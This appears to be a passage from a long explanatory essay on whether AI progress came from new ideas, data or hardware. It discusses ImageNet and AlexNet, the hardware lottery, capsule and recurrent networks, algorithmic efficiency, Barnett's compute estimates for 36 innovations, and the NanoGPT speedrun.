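This history makes ImageNet hard to classify as either an idea or an input. It is a dataset, but it came from a theory about what was holding back computer vision, and for several years the evidence seemed to be against that theory. Carrying out the idea also required Mechanical Turk, which had opened only a couple of years before Li needed it. An equally stubborn researcher in 1997 would have faced those 18 years of labelling, with far fewer photographs on the web to label.

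Krizhevsky and colleagues added an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, calling Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". In 2010, Cireşan's group had instead given the credit to hardware. Both can be right, because MNIST was small enough that an old algorithm needed only more computing power, while recognising a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs also required more examples.

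### Were the images and the GPUs enough?

Whether the breakthrough needed new ideas depends on how far the older methods could have gone with the new images and GPUs. The 2012 ImageNet contest comes close to testing this, because all the teams had the same images and any of them could have bought a GTX 580.

The first two contests are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2010 the fastest of these cards were barely available, and writing the software took time. Krizhevsky already had a fast program for training convolutional networks on GPUs when Sutskever proposed the ImageNet project in 2011, and he still spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. A rival starting from scratch in 2010 might not have finished any sooner.

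The 2012 contest is more informative. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* lists errors of 27.1% for Xerox's team and 27.0% for a team from Oxford. Xerox's team had won the year before with 25.8%. Both teams had had the images for two years, Cireşan's results were public, and their scores were not improving. The Oxford group then switched to deep networks. In 2014 it came second with an error of 7.3%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Better chips and two years of other people's work helped, but a fall from 27% to 7% in the same laboratory is hard to explain without the change of method.

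The older methods still lagged behind when given even more data. Krizhevsky also trained a network on a version of ImageNet with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. The network had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published alternative. That gap is about twice as wide as the one in the contest, although the task was harder.

Rival groups could have bought the same GPUs, but few had any reason to. The 2017 reprint of "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" recalls that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field believed that people had to design such systems by hand. Part of what was missing, then, was the knowledge that plain backpropagation would work on real photographs if the network and the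 dataset were big enough, and nobody could have been sure of that without trying it.

The hardware and data used for AlexNet were available before dropout, one of its main techniques. CUDA dates from 2007, ImageNet was complete in 2009, and the GTX 580 was on sale by January 2011. Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two others published dropout in 2012, a few months before the contest result. If AlexNet could not have won without dropout, then the last requirement to be met was a new idea. The AlexNet paper gives no figure that would settle this. But the inventors of dropout were largely the people building AlexNet, and their large network kept overfitting. Without the GPUs and images that led them to this problem, they might well not have looked for such a technique in 2012.

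### Could ordinary processors have done it?

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Two cards running for five to six days make about 11 days of work for a single GPU. Cireşan's largest networks ran about 60 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. At that ratio one processor would have needed

11 × 60 = 660 days

or nearly two years, for a single run. Understanding AI puts the advantage in the hundreds, which would mean several years. And one run was not enough. A year of tuning leaves room for about 60 runs of six days each, and at nearly two years a run, the same amount of trial and error would have taken over a century.

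Many processors together could have done it faster, and Google was using that approach at the same time. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. It trained on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. As the network learned to compress and rebuild each frame, some neurons came to respond to particular things. One detected whether a picture contained a face with 81.7% accuracy, where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Another responded to cats, which is why people remember the network as the cat network.

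A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues at Stanford and NVIDIA repeated the experiment on GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) describes how they trained networks of over a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Their best face neuron scored 88.2% on a similar test, so twelve GPUs had done a comparable job to the earlier experiment's 16,000 cores.

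That ratio overstates the speed of the chips, because the 1,000 machines had to keep sending corrections to one another and the two groups' training methods differed somewhat. The Stanford group also redesigned the network so that whole blocks of neurons shared the same patch of the image, which turned the calculation into the dense matrix multiplication that GPUs do well. This is a small example of the selective effect that Hooker describes.

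A company with 1,000 machines could train a network of AlexNet's size without GPUs, but two graduate students needed them, and the cheaper equipment greatly widened the circle of people who could try. The cat network was trained on far more equipment than AlexNet but did not set off the same change in computer vision. The two aren't directly comparable, because the cat network used images without labels and tackled a different task. Coates and colleagues trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines, and its best neurons were slightly worse at picking out faces and cats than those of a network a sixth of its size. They wrote that they had not yet found the algorithms and design to make use of the extra scale.

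### How much computing could later ideas have saved?

AlexNet achieved its result with the ideas of 2012, and later ideas might have achieved it with much weaker chips. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI trained AlexNet and a series of later networks on the same ImageNet photographs. They counted the arithmetic each network needed to include the right category in its top five guesses 79.1% of the time, the level their AlexNet reached. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less arithmetic than AlexNet. It passed through the training images 4 times instead of 90 and did about half as much arithmetic on each image.

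Several ideas contributed, but Hernandez and Brown did not measure each contribution separately. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network during training to keep them in a steady range. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Sparser designs leave out connections that contribute little. Automated searches tried many designs and kept the best.

To translate the saving into years of hardware progress, suppose that the computing power a laboratory can buy for a given price doubles every two years. Then 44 times is log₂ 44 ≈ 5.5 doublings, and

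5.5 × 2 ≈ 11 years

By that estimate, someone who knew the methods of 2019 could have matched AlexNet with chips from about 2001, in the same training time and for the same money. The 44-fold saving in compute is also about as large as the advantage of using a GPU, since Cireşan's group found GPUs 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Chips improved smoothly. In reality CUDA made a large amount of computing power available to researchers quite suddenly in 2007, so hardware from 2001 may have been further behind than the doubling rule implies.
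- Fewer operations mean proportionally less time. Sparse designs often keep a chip less busy, and older machines had much less memory for the network and the images.
- AlexNet needed all its training. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. Counting only those, the saving falls to 30 times, or just under ten years.
- The images existed. EfficientNet-b0 went through them fewer times, but it still trained on all 1.28 million of them, and no such collection existed in 2001.

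Some omissions lower the estimate instead. Hernandez and Brown tuned the later networks very little for this target. They also measured progress only from AlexNet onward, so the figure of 44 leaves out whatever computing AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier methods. They suspect that this saving was larger, since scaling up an older system to match a new one can take a hundred times the computing or more, but they did not try to measure it.

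The factor of 44 counts only the final training run of each network, so it leaves out the compute used to develop the ideas. Automated search found much of EfficientNet's design by training and comparing many candidates, and the people who designed the earlier networks had also run many experiments. A researcher in 2001 could have trained the finished design but would have had great difficulty finding it, because every experiment would have run on 2001 chips.

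## Does the available hardware decide which research ideas win?

EfficientNet, which matched AlexNet with 44 times less arithmetic, is slower in practice than its operation count suggests. Lavin (2024) timed EfficientNet models on an NVIDIA A5000 GPU and found that they used only 5% to 8% of the chip's peak speed. A network that Lavin designed to suit the GPU, running on specially written code, used 47% to 55%. The time a network takes depends on both quantities:

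time = number of operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × share of the peak in use)

At those shares, Lavin's network could do roughly six to eleven times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet in the same time. A comparison by operation count might therefore favour EfficientNet even if Lavin's network runs faster. In her essay on the hardware lottery, Hooker argues that such mismatches have decided whether whole research programmes succeed or fail.

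### Hooker's argument and its historical cases

Hooker starts by explaining why people who worked on hardware, software and algorithms had little reason to talk to each other. The first computers were built for a single job, so nobody could separate the program from the machine. That changed after 1965, when the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. The next ordinary processor could overtake a special-purpose chip, so few companies tried to design one. Machine-learning researchers had no influence over chips and learned to treat them as fixed.

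Yet a breakthrough needs all three to fit together. A researcher who tries a good idea on the wrong machine gets a poor result, and may reasonably conclude that the idea is bad. Hooker thinks this danger is growing because chip makers have gone back to specialised designs, this time built for today's neural networks.

Her earliest case is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a mechanical computer that could in principle have run any program. Babbage never completed it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. He died in 1871, and others did not rediscover ideas such as memory and conditional branching until the 1940s, when they had vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar. The case shows that hardware can be a necessary input, but it is a poor example of a lottery because no inferior design won in the engine's place.

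Neural networks are the central case. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field accepted deep networks only decades later. Hooker blames the von Neumann bottleneck, which arises because an ordinary processor keeps its data in a separate memory and fetches it through a single channel. If a fully connected network had 60 million four-byte weights and the channel carried a billion bytes a second, fetching the weights once would take about a quarter of a second. A network training on one example at a time uses each weight only once per fetch in the forward pass, so a faster calculating unit would spend more time idle.

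The bottleneck in fetching weights can't be the whole explanation, because running 100 examples together uses each fetched weight 100 times, and the limit then becomes the processor's small number of calculating units. Hooker also goes too far in writing that training networks with several layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun had a seven-layer network in 1998. But Cireşan set a digit-reading record with old methods once a GPU made the training practical, which is strong evidence that slow hardware had made a good method look bad.

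Engineers built unusual computers in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Hooker, most of those that came into use, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited logic programming better than neural networks. A few teams made neural-network chips, but each redesign was expensive and there was no mass market to cover the cost.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that handle logical expressions well. This made it easy to write the if-then rules of symbolic AI, the tradition that produced expert systems. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people working on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Better tools arrived with Matlab in 1992 and the Torch library in 2002. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI's tools helped keep it popular for so long. They probably did,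 but symbolic AI research also shaped those tools, since John McCarthy had created LISP for it in the late 1950s.

### Why matrix multiplication runs so fast

Modern GPUs have several kinds of calculating unit. As *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) explains, NVIDIA's tensor cores do the matrix multiplication, and other units handle the remaining arithmetic, including exponentials. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) estimates the time NVIDIA's Blackwell chips need for one block of a calculation that language models perform constantly. The block's two matrix products, which contain about 8.4 million multiplications in total, take 2,048 clock cycles, and its 32,768 exponentials take the same time. One exponential therefore takes as long as 256 multiplications. A network that consisted mostly of exponentials would leave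 the tensor cores, the fastest part of the chip, idle.

Irregular calculations have a different problem. Pruning, for example, sets the least useful weights of a network to zero. If 90% of the weights are zero, only a tenth of the multiplications are still needed, but they are scattered across the matrix. Tensor cores work on whole blocks, so they multiply by the zeros as well, and a program that skips the zeros takes time to find the other weights. In 2020 Hooker listed this kind of pruning among the techniques that worked well but did not suit existing chips. Programs that make a different choice for each example also run badly, because a GPU runs its threads in groups that carry out the same instruction together. When half a group takes one branch and half takes another, the whole group has to run both.

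Sequential calculations are the hardest to speed up. If every step needs the result of the previous one, a chip with thousands of processing units can split the work only within a single step.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks combine several of these difficulties. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, but a capsule outputs a vector, or list of numbers, that describes part of an object. The vector's length gives the probability that the part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. Each capsule sends a prediction, or "vote", to every capsule in the next layer. A capsule for noses, for example, might predict the position and tilt of the whole face. The program combines the votes, gives more weight to those that agree with the result, and repeats this several times. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton introduced this version in 2017, hoping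 it would recognise objects from new angles better than convolutional networks do.

A small example shows why capsule layers are slow on a GPU. Two layers of 16 capsules, each with eight numbers, need a separate 8-by-8 matrix for every pair of capsules, one from each layer. That makes 256 matrices and 16,384 weights. An ordinary layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has as many weights and does as many multiplications, but it adds the products up into 128 numbers straight away. The capsule layer has to keep all 256 votes, or 2,048 numbers, for the rounds of voting, which have to run one after another. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) traces the slowness of one common type of capsule layer to its many small matrix multiplications, which standard software does not handle well.

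In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Google researchers Barham and Isard (2019) blame both chips and the software written for them for the difficulty of running capsules efficiently. Engineers make GPU code fast by hand-tuning a small number of routines, called kernels. A researcher whose calculation doesn't match any of the kernels has to write a new one or use a tool that generates it. According to Adrian Colyer's summary of the paper, capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but ran into trouble on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of automatic search produced code eight times slower than the best available. The most practical solution for capsules was to build them out of existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

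Some of that penalty was avoidable. *Tensor Comprehensions* (Vasilache, Zinenko et al., 2018) presented a tool that generates GPU code for new operations. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) at Princeton University used it to train a capsule network 2.2 times faster without needing a new chip.

Capsules may also have failed because of flaws in their design. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 capsule designs on small images. The voting was supposed to assemble parts into objects differently for each image, but in the middle layers it hardly varied between images. Many capsules also stopped working during training. In one design with 16 per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active. The paper attributes this to corrections that shrink as they pass back through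 the layers. The best capsule network it cites classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly on its first guess, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

The ImageNet comparison is not entirely fair, since the rivals had had far more computing power and years of tuning. The dead capsules are stronger evidence against the design, because they appeared in networks small enough to train without trouble, so a faster chip would not have prevented them. Capsule networks are therefore good evidence that unusual designs are hard to try, but only weak evidence that hardware has kept the field from finding a better way of recognising images.

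### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before the transformer, the leading networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, called its state:

new state = f(previous state, next word)

To calculate the state after word 1,000, the computer must first calculate the 999 states before it. It can process many texts at once, but it must process the words in each text one at a time.

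The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, has no such chain within a layer. Its main operation, attention, compares each word with the other words in the text and combines information from the relevant ones. During training the whole text is already available, so the computer can make all these comparisons together as a few large matrix multiplications. A text of 1,000 words requires up to a million comparisons, and a text twice as long requires four times as many. The transformer can therefore do more arithmetic than a recurrent network and still finish sooner. This advantage applies mainly to training, because a transformer also has to produce one word at a time when it writes text.

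*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the transformer's fit with the available hardware attracted investment, better software and more experiments, which made the architecture's success look more inevitable than it was. The paper also accepts that this does not prove the alternatives were better.

Recurrent networks could still succeed on GPUs. Saphra and colleagues recount that the idea of translating with two networks, one to process the sentence and one to produce the translation, dates from 1997 and returned in 2013 as GPUs grew more powerful. Within a few years such systems, many of them recurrent, dominated the annual translation contests, and Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016. Recurrent networks ran fast enough on GPUs to beat the older statistical systems, but they lost their lead to a later design that used the same chips better.

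*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether they would have kept it if training had been equally fast. Its program guesses all 1,000 states of a text at once, replaces f with a straight-line approximation near each guess, solves the simplified problem and uses the answer as its next guess. The simplified problem is easy to split across processors because two consecutive straight-line steps can be merged into one. Merging in pairs takes about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps, and three guesses were enough in the group's experiments.

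A group at Apple used a mathematical method to train recurrent networks on ordinary GPUs up to 665 times faster than with the step-by-step method. Its recurrent networks with 7 billion weights predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. This suggests that slow training was a large part of why recurrent networks lost, though the test is not clean, because the group simplified the networks to make the method's equations faster to solve. The recurrent networks also did no better than the transformers, so it is hard to argue from this result that GPUs had held back a superior method.

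### What breaks when software moves to another chip

A researcher whose idea doesn't suit GPUs could try another kind of chip. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works. From each of three popular machine-learning libraries (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX), they chose the 20 most-used functions and about 50 others, selected at random from rare to common. They then ran the library's own tests of these functions on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a Google TPU, and counted a function as failing if any of its tests did not run properly.

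| Library | Functions failing on the GPU | Functions failing on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Even among PyTorch's most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that did run, more than 80% took over ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. One function that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. In JAX, by contrast, 92% of the functions were faster on the TPU.

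The contrast between PyTorch and JAX suggests that software caused most of the trouble. Both ran on the same TPU, but JAX was designed with it in mind, while PyTorch added TPU support later through a separate library. Across the three libraries, operations failed most often because nobody had written a version of them for that chip.

Mince and colleagues tested short functions, which exaggerates delays such as moving data to the chip that matter less in a training run lasting days. They also used library versions from early 2023 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current versions. Switching to a newer GPU, the A100, left the failure rates almost unchanged, which is consistent with missing code being the main problem.

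### Perhaps the winners were better

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out the case against the hardware lottery idea in Computer Architecture Today in October 2025, though they don't fully accept it. The case draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the idea that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power eventually win. On this view, deep learning won fairly because it kept improving as researchers gave it more computation. And if everyone uses the same kind of chip, ideas at least compete under the same conditions.

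They reply that the conditions are the same for everyone but suit some ideas much better than others. When people say that a method makes good use of computing power, they nearly always mean power from chips that specialise in matrix multiplication. The reply is fair if the question is which method is best in principle. But for a laboratory that needs a working translation system this year, speed on the chips it can buy is a real merit and a fair reason to choose a method.

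Benchmarks can also help decide which ideas win, though any bias in BLEU towards phrase-based translation was too weak to stop neural networks from replacing those systems. Capsule networks seem more likely to have been disadvantaged by a benchmark, because they were designed to recognise objects from new angles and ImageNet scores don't directly reward that. But they had trouble even with that task, since Mitterreiter and colleagues cite a study in which removing the voting made capsule networks better at coping with rotated and distorted images.

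### Does hardware follow ideas?

Since 2012, chip designers have increasingly worked to suit neural networks, whereas the lottery thesis treats hardware as outside researchers' control. Google developed its first TPU alongside TensorFlow, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reports that it performed 30 to 80 times more neural-network operations per watt. In a smaller example, the slow exponentials on Blackwell held up the transformer's attention calculation, so NVIDIA doubled their speed in the next version, Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA says that its Rubin GPU calculates exponentials in a common 16-bit format four times as fast as Blackwell. A hardware weakness that might have counted against transformers was largely gone within a generation or two.

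Chips can be designed to suit particular algorithms, which is a serious objection to the idea that hardware decides everything, but this helps established methods most. Hooker notes that a new chip pays off only if people will still need it in three years or more, so designers aim at calculations with proven commercial demand. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the resulting loop, in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. An unusual idea has to work well on chips designed for competing methods before anyone will build a chip for it.

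Neural networks succeeded in 2012 partly because GPUs, designed for games, happened to suit them. Earlier successes, such as LeCun's cheque reader, had not created a large enough market to sustain the specialised chips of the 1990s. The suitable hardware of 2012 was therefore partly luck, while most later hardware was developed because neural networks had succeeded.

Researchers can sometimes work ahead of the available hardware. Saphra and colleagues advise them to write algorithms for chips that aren't widely available yet, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make those chips. Hardware support for pruned networks developed roughly this way. When Hooker wrote in 2020, the first chips to support some forms of pruning had just gone on sale, years after researchers had shown that it worked.

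### Telling a hardware loser from a bad idea

Finding out how a failed idea would have done on other hardware is difficult but possible, and the equation for running time at the start of this section can help. A method that needs few operations but uses only 5% of the chip's capacity may just be running on the wrong chip, whereas one that needs too many operations is slow because of its own design.

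The simplest experiment is to compare two methods after the same number of operations and training examples, regardless of how long each takes. The networks would have to be small enough for the slower method to finish. If the slower method learns at least as much from each operation, it could have lost because of the hardware. If it learns less, a chip that ran it at full speed wouldn't be enough to make it win. The comparison should cover several network sizes, because a method can do well in a small network and stop improving in a larger one. That is roughly what happened to capsule networks, which did very well on handwritten digits but failed to scale.

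Better code is the next thing to try. When Danieli's group found a parallel way to train recurrent networks, most of the speed difference turned out to depend on the algorithm. If the gap survives years of work by good programmers, the chip is more likely to be the cause. Engineers can then estimate how fast the method would run on a different chip by counting its calculations and the data it has to move, or simulate that chip in software before anyone manufactures it.

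The most convincing evidence comes from old ideas that start to win, largely unchanged, after the hardware changes. Cireşan's digit recognizer is the clearest example. But this kind of evidence comes too late to help anyone decide what to build.

All of these comparisons can mislead if one method has been tuned more than the other. Thousands of people have spent years finding good settings for transformers, and a new method tested with its inventor's first guesses will usually lose. A fair trial would give both methods the same number of tuning runs. But if a method uses a tenth as much of the chip's capacity, each run with the same number of operations takes ten times as long, so the ideas most likely to have lost because of hardware also need the most chip time to test.

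## Which advances needed no new hardware or data?

New methods sometimes succeed with hardware and data that researchers have had for years. The clearest examples would also have worked on the equipment of five or ten years earlier. Support vector machines, residual connections and the Adam optimiser come close to that standard. FlashAttention and step-by-step prompting needed no new equipment either, but they improved transformers and very large language models, which did not exist ten years earlier.

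### Five changes of method

In the 1990s many researchers came to prefer support vector machines to neural networks. If two kinds of examples are drawn as points on a sheet of paper, many lines might separate them, and a support vector machine chooses the one with the widest gap on either side. If no straight line works, the kernel trick lets the program calculate as though each example had many more features, without computing those features. It needs only a similarity score for each pair of examples.

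Vladimir Vapnik worked on the widest-gap idea in Moscow in the 1960s, and the mathematics behind the kernel trick is about as old. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik combined the two at Bell Labs in 1992, but they could have done it on older machines. For 500 examples, the table of pairwise scores has 250,000 entries and takes up about a megabyte at four bytes each. A good minicomputer of the early 1980s could hold that. Of the five advances, this one comes closest to a change of paradigm, because it turned researchers from designing networks to choosing kernels and made skill with neural networks less valuable for a time, though the standard problems and the scores stayed much the same.

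Residual connections made it possible to train much deeper networks by adding a layer's input to what the layer computes from it. A layer that isn't needed can compute values close to zero and pass its input on almost unchanged. The addition also gives gradients a direct path back to earlier layers during training. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the design in 2015, after finding that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on the training images, which ruled out overfitting as the cause. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised an ordinary network's top-1 error from 27.9% to 28.5%, but cut a residual network's from 27.9% to 25.0%.

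The same effect appears on CIFAR-10, a 2009 dataset. A 56-layer residual network does about 125 million multiplications per image, and He's group trained it on about 8 million images, counting repeats. At six operations per multiplication, training took about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A GTX 580, the GPU model used to train AlexNet, would need roughly an hour for this at full speed and several hours in practice. Researchers could therefore have found the idea with 2010 hardware. An ordinary 2005 processor might have needed weeks for each run. Residual connections improved the deep-learning paradigm without replacing it, and transformers now use them.

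The Adam optimiser, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, changes the size of the training steps. The basic method shifts each weight in proportion to its slope, meaning how strongly the error responds to that weight. Slopes can differ a thousandfold, so a setting that suits one weight may be far too large for another. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the slope and one of its square, and uses them to calculate

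step = learning rate × average slope ÷ √(average squared slope)

With Adam, a weight with a steady slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a steady slope of 10. If a slope keeps changing sign, its average is near zero and the weight hardly moves. Adam takes about a dozen operations per weight for each batch. Training on a batch of 100 examples already takes about 600 operations per weight, so Adam adds about 2%. The extra memory is a bigger burden, at two numbers per weight, but a computer from 2004 could have used Adam on most networks it could train at all. Adam made existing networks easier to train, so it is an improvement within the paradigm.

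FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and colleagues (2022), reorders the attention calculation so that it moves less data. In a text of 8,000 tokens, comparing every token with every other gives 64 million scores. The usual programs wrote these scores to the GPU's main memory and read them back several times, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention loads small blocks of data into the fast memory on the chip, calculates their scores, adds the scores' contribution to a running result and discards the scores. Each score has to be divided by a total that is available only after the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and rescales the result as each block arrives. The final result is the same as that of the usual programs, apart from rounding.

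The GPUs of 2017 could have run such a program, but in 2012 there were no transformers to use it on. The idea is also valuable mainly because a chip's main memory is slower than its calculating units. Techniques like this can matter greatly to a paradigm without changing it, since their main benefit, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, is that they make much larger models practical.

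Chain-of-thought prompting needs no extra training. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) put a few worked solutions in front of a question, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing out steps lets it do more calculation before it answers, and it can use its earlier results. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model got right rose from 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, so the idea would have failed in 2017, when nobody had trained a large enough model, but it could have worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The technique itself was a better way to use existing models, though laboratories later built on it by training models to reason at length.

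### The compute behind 36 innovations

Five chosen cases can't show how common such advances are. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, made a more systematic list in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). It catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

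For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and added them up. The totals include ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. Barnett also recorded the hardware's speed, and got some figures by writing to the papers' authors.

The original transformer paper comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. At full speed they could have done all the work in under six days. Eight GTX 580s, at about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second each, would have needed

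4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (8 × 1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or about 36 days, and probably several months in practice. Their small memories would have been a nuisance, but large collections of translated text already existed because statistical translation systems trained on them. A determined group could probably have shown that the transformer worked around 2011, had anyone thought of it. It is also the only one of the 36 innovations with a good claim to have changed a paradigm. The others make models of this kind better, or cheaper to train.

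Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on computing. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, a GPU NVIDIA launched in 2022. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

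However, the two limits rule out different innovations. Nine of the 36 used negligible FLOP, and eight of those nine are ways to do the same mathematics more efficiently. Their inventors could check that the answers were right without training whole models, but most of them needed many chips to test whether the method was fast. Five of the nine used hardware with between 2 and 60 times the capacity of eight H100s. If GPT-2's training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, only about 14 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's table fall within both limits. The table gives no hardware figure for 13 innovations, 12 of which used more FLOP than GPT-2, so the result for eight H100s is less certain than the result for GPT-2's compute.

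These figures leave out a lot of computing. A group that tried 20 designs and published one may have used many times what its paper reports. Barnett's totals also exclude later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in large models, the earlier research it built on, and everything that companies kept secret. But researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller experiments, stopped the unpromising ones sooner or waited longer. The totals therefore measure the computing used for successful papers, which may be more or less than a discovery requires.

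Excluding the nine cases that used negligible compute, the compute per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. One 2024 innovation, training a model to predict several tokens ahead, used nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the transformer paper. This growth may reflect both what well-funded researchers could afford and a need to test ideas on larger models, but Barnett's data cannot separate the two.

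### Eight chips and a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, comes close to an experiment in which only the ideas change. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Since e³·²⁸ ≈ 27, a model at the target is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's description from early 2025, let contestants change almost anything except the streams of training and test text, and require enough runs to show that a record was not luck.

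The starting point was a 45-minute run by Andrej Karpathy and others in May 2024, which matched the smallest version of GPT-2. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The latest record, by Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, is 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the first run. These changes made the largest proportional cuts:

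| Change | Training time | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Hints from a table of word sequences | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 83% |
| A bundle of changes, including a cheaper way to score possible next tokens | 67.6 s to 39.9 s | 41% |
| Squared ReLU and other changes to the layers and starting weights | 22.3 min to 15.2 min | 32% |
| Better learning rate and a new way to encode word positions | 45 min to 31.4 min | 30% |
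| FlexAttention, a tool for skipping unneeded comparisons between tokens | 7.2 min to 5.0 min | 30% |
| Extra connections between layers, with smaller adjustments | 10.8 min to 8.2 min | 24% |
| The Muon optimiser | 31.4 min to 24.9 min | 21% |

Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text that records which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps because a network learns little from a passage that appears only once or twice in its training data, whereas the table can store it exactly. Counting word sequences was standard in language modelling before neural networks.

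The 6.7-second record needed no new hardware, but it isolates the effect of new ideas less well than the earlier records do, because the table draws on about 50 times as much text as the record model of early 2025 trained on. Excluding this last record, the improvement is still about 68-fold.

Muon made a smaller cut but has had more influence outside the contest. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon treats the update to a layer as a single matrix and evens it out so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest. The standard way to calculate this would have been too slow, so the inventors replaced it with a short series of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. According to Ecosyste.ms, training with Muon produces about 1.5 times as much learning per example for less than 2% more time. Two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used Muon.

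Few of the other gains came from new inventions. METR classified the records up to March 2026 (four of them credited partly to AI agents) by where the main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the whole 31-fold gain. Inventions became more common later, making up a third of the records after the first 20. The contest is strong evidence that better methods can replace a great deal of hardware, but weaker evidence that eight chips are enough to discover those methods, because other people had already run many of the experiments.

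Most of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes a larger share to engineering. Its rough estimates for a set of changes in 2025 add up to 9 seconds saved by engineering and 19 by machine-learning ideas. Even the ideas depended partly on the chip. Several records do some of their arithmetic in an 8-bit floating-point format, which runs fast on the H100 but not on its predecessor, the A100.

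None of the records changed the paradigm, and the contest's format makes such a change unlikely. Every entry has to assign probabilities to the same text and reach the same score in seconds or minutes, so a method that learned in a different way, or was good at something else, could not win.

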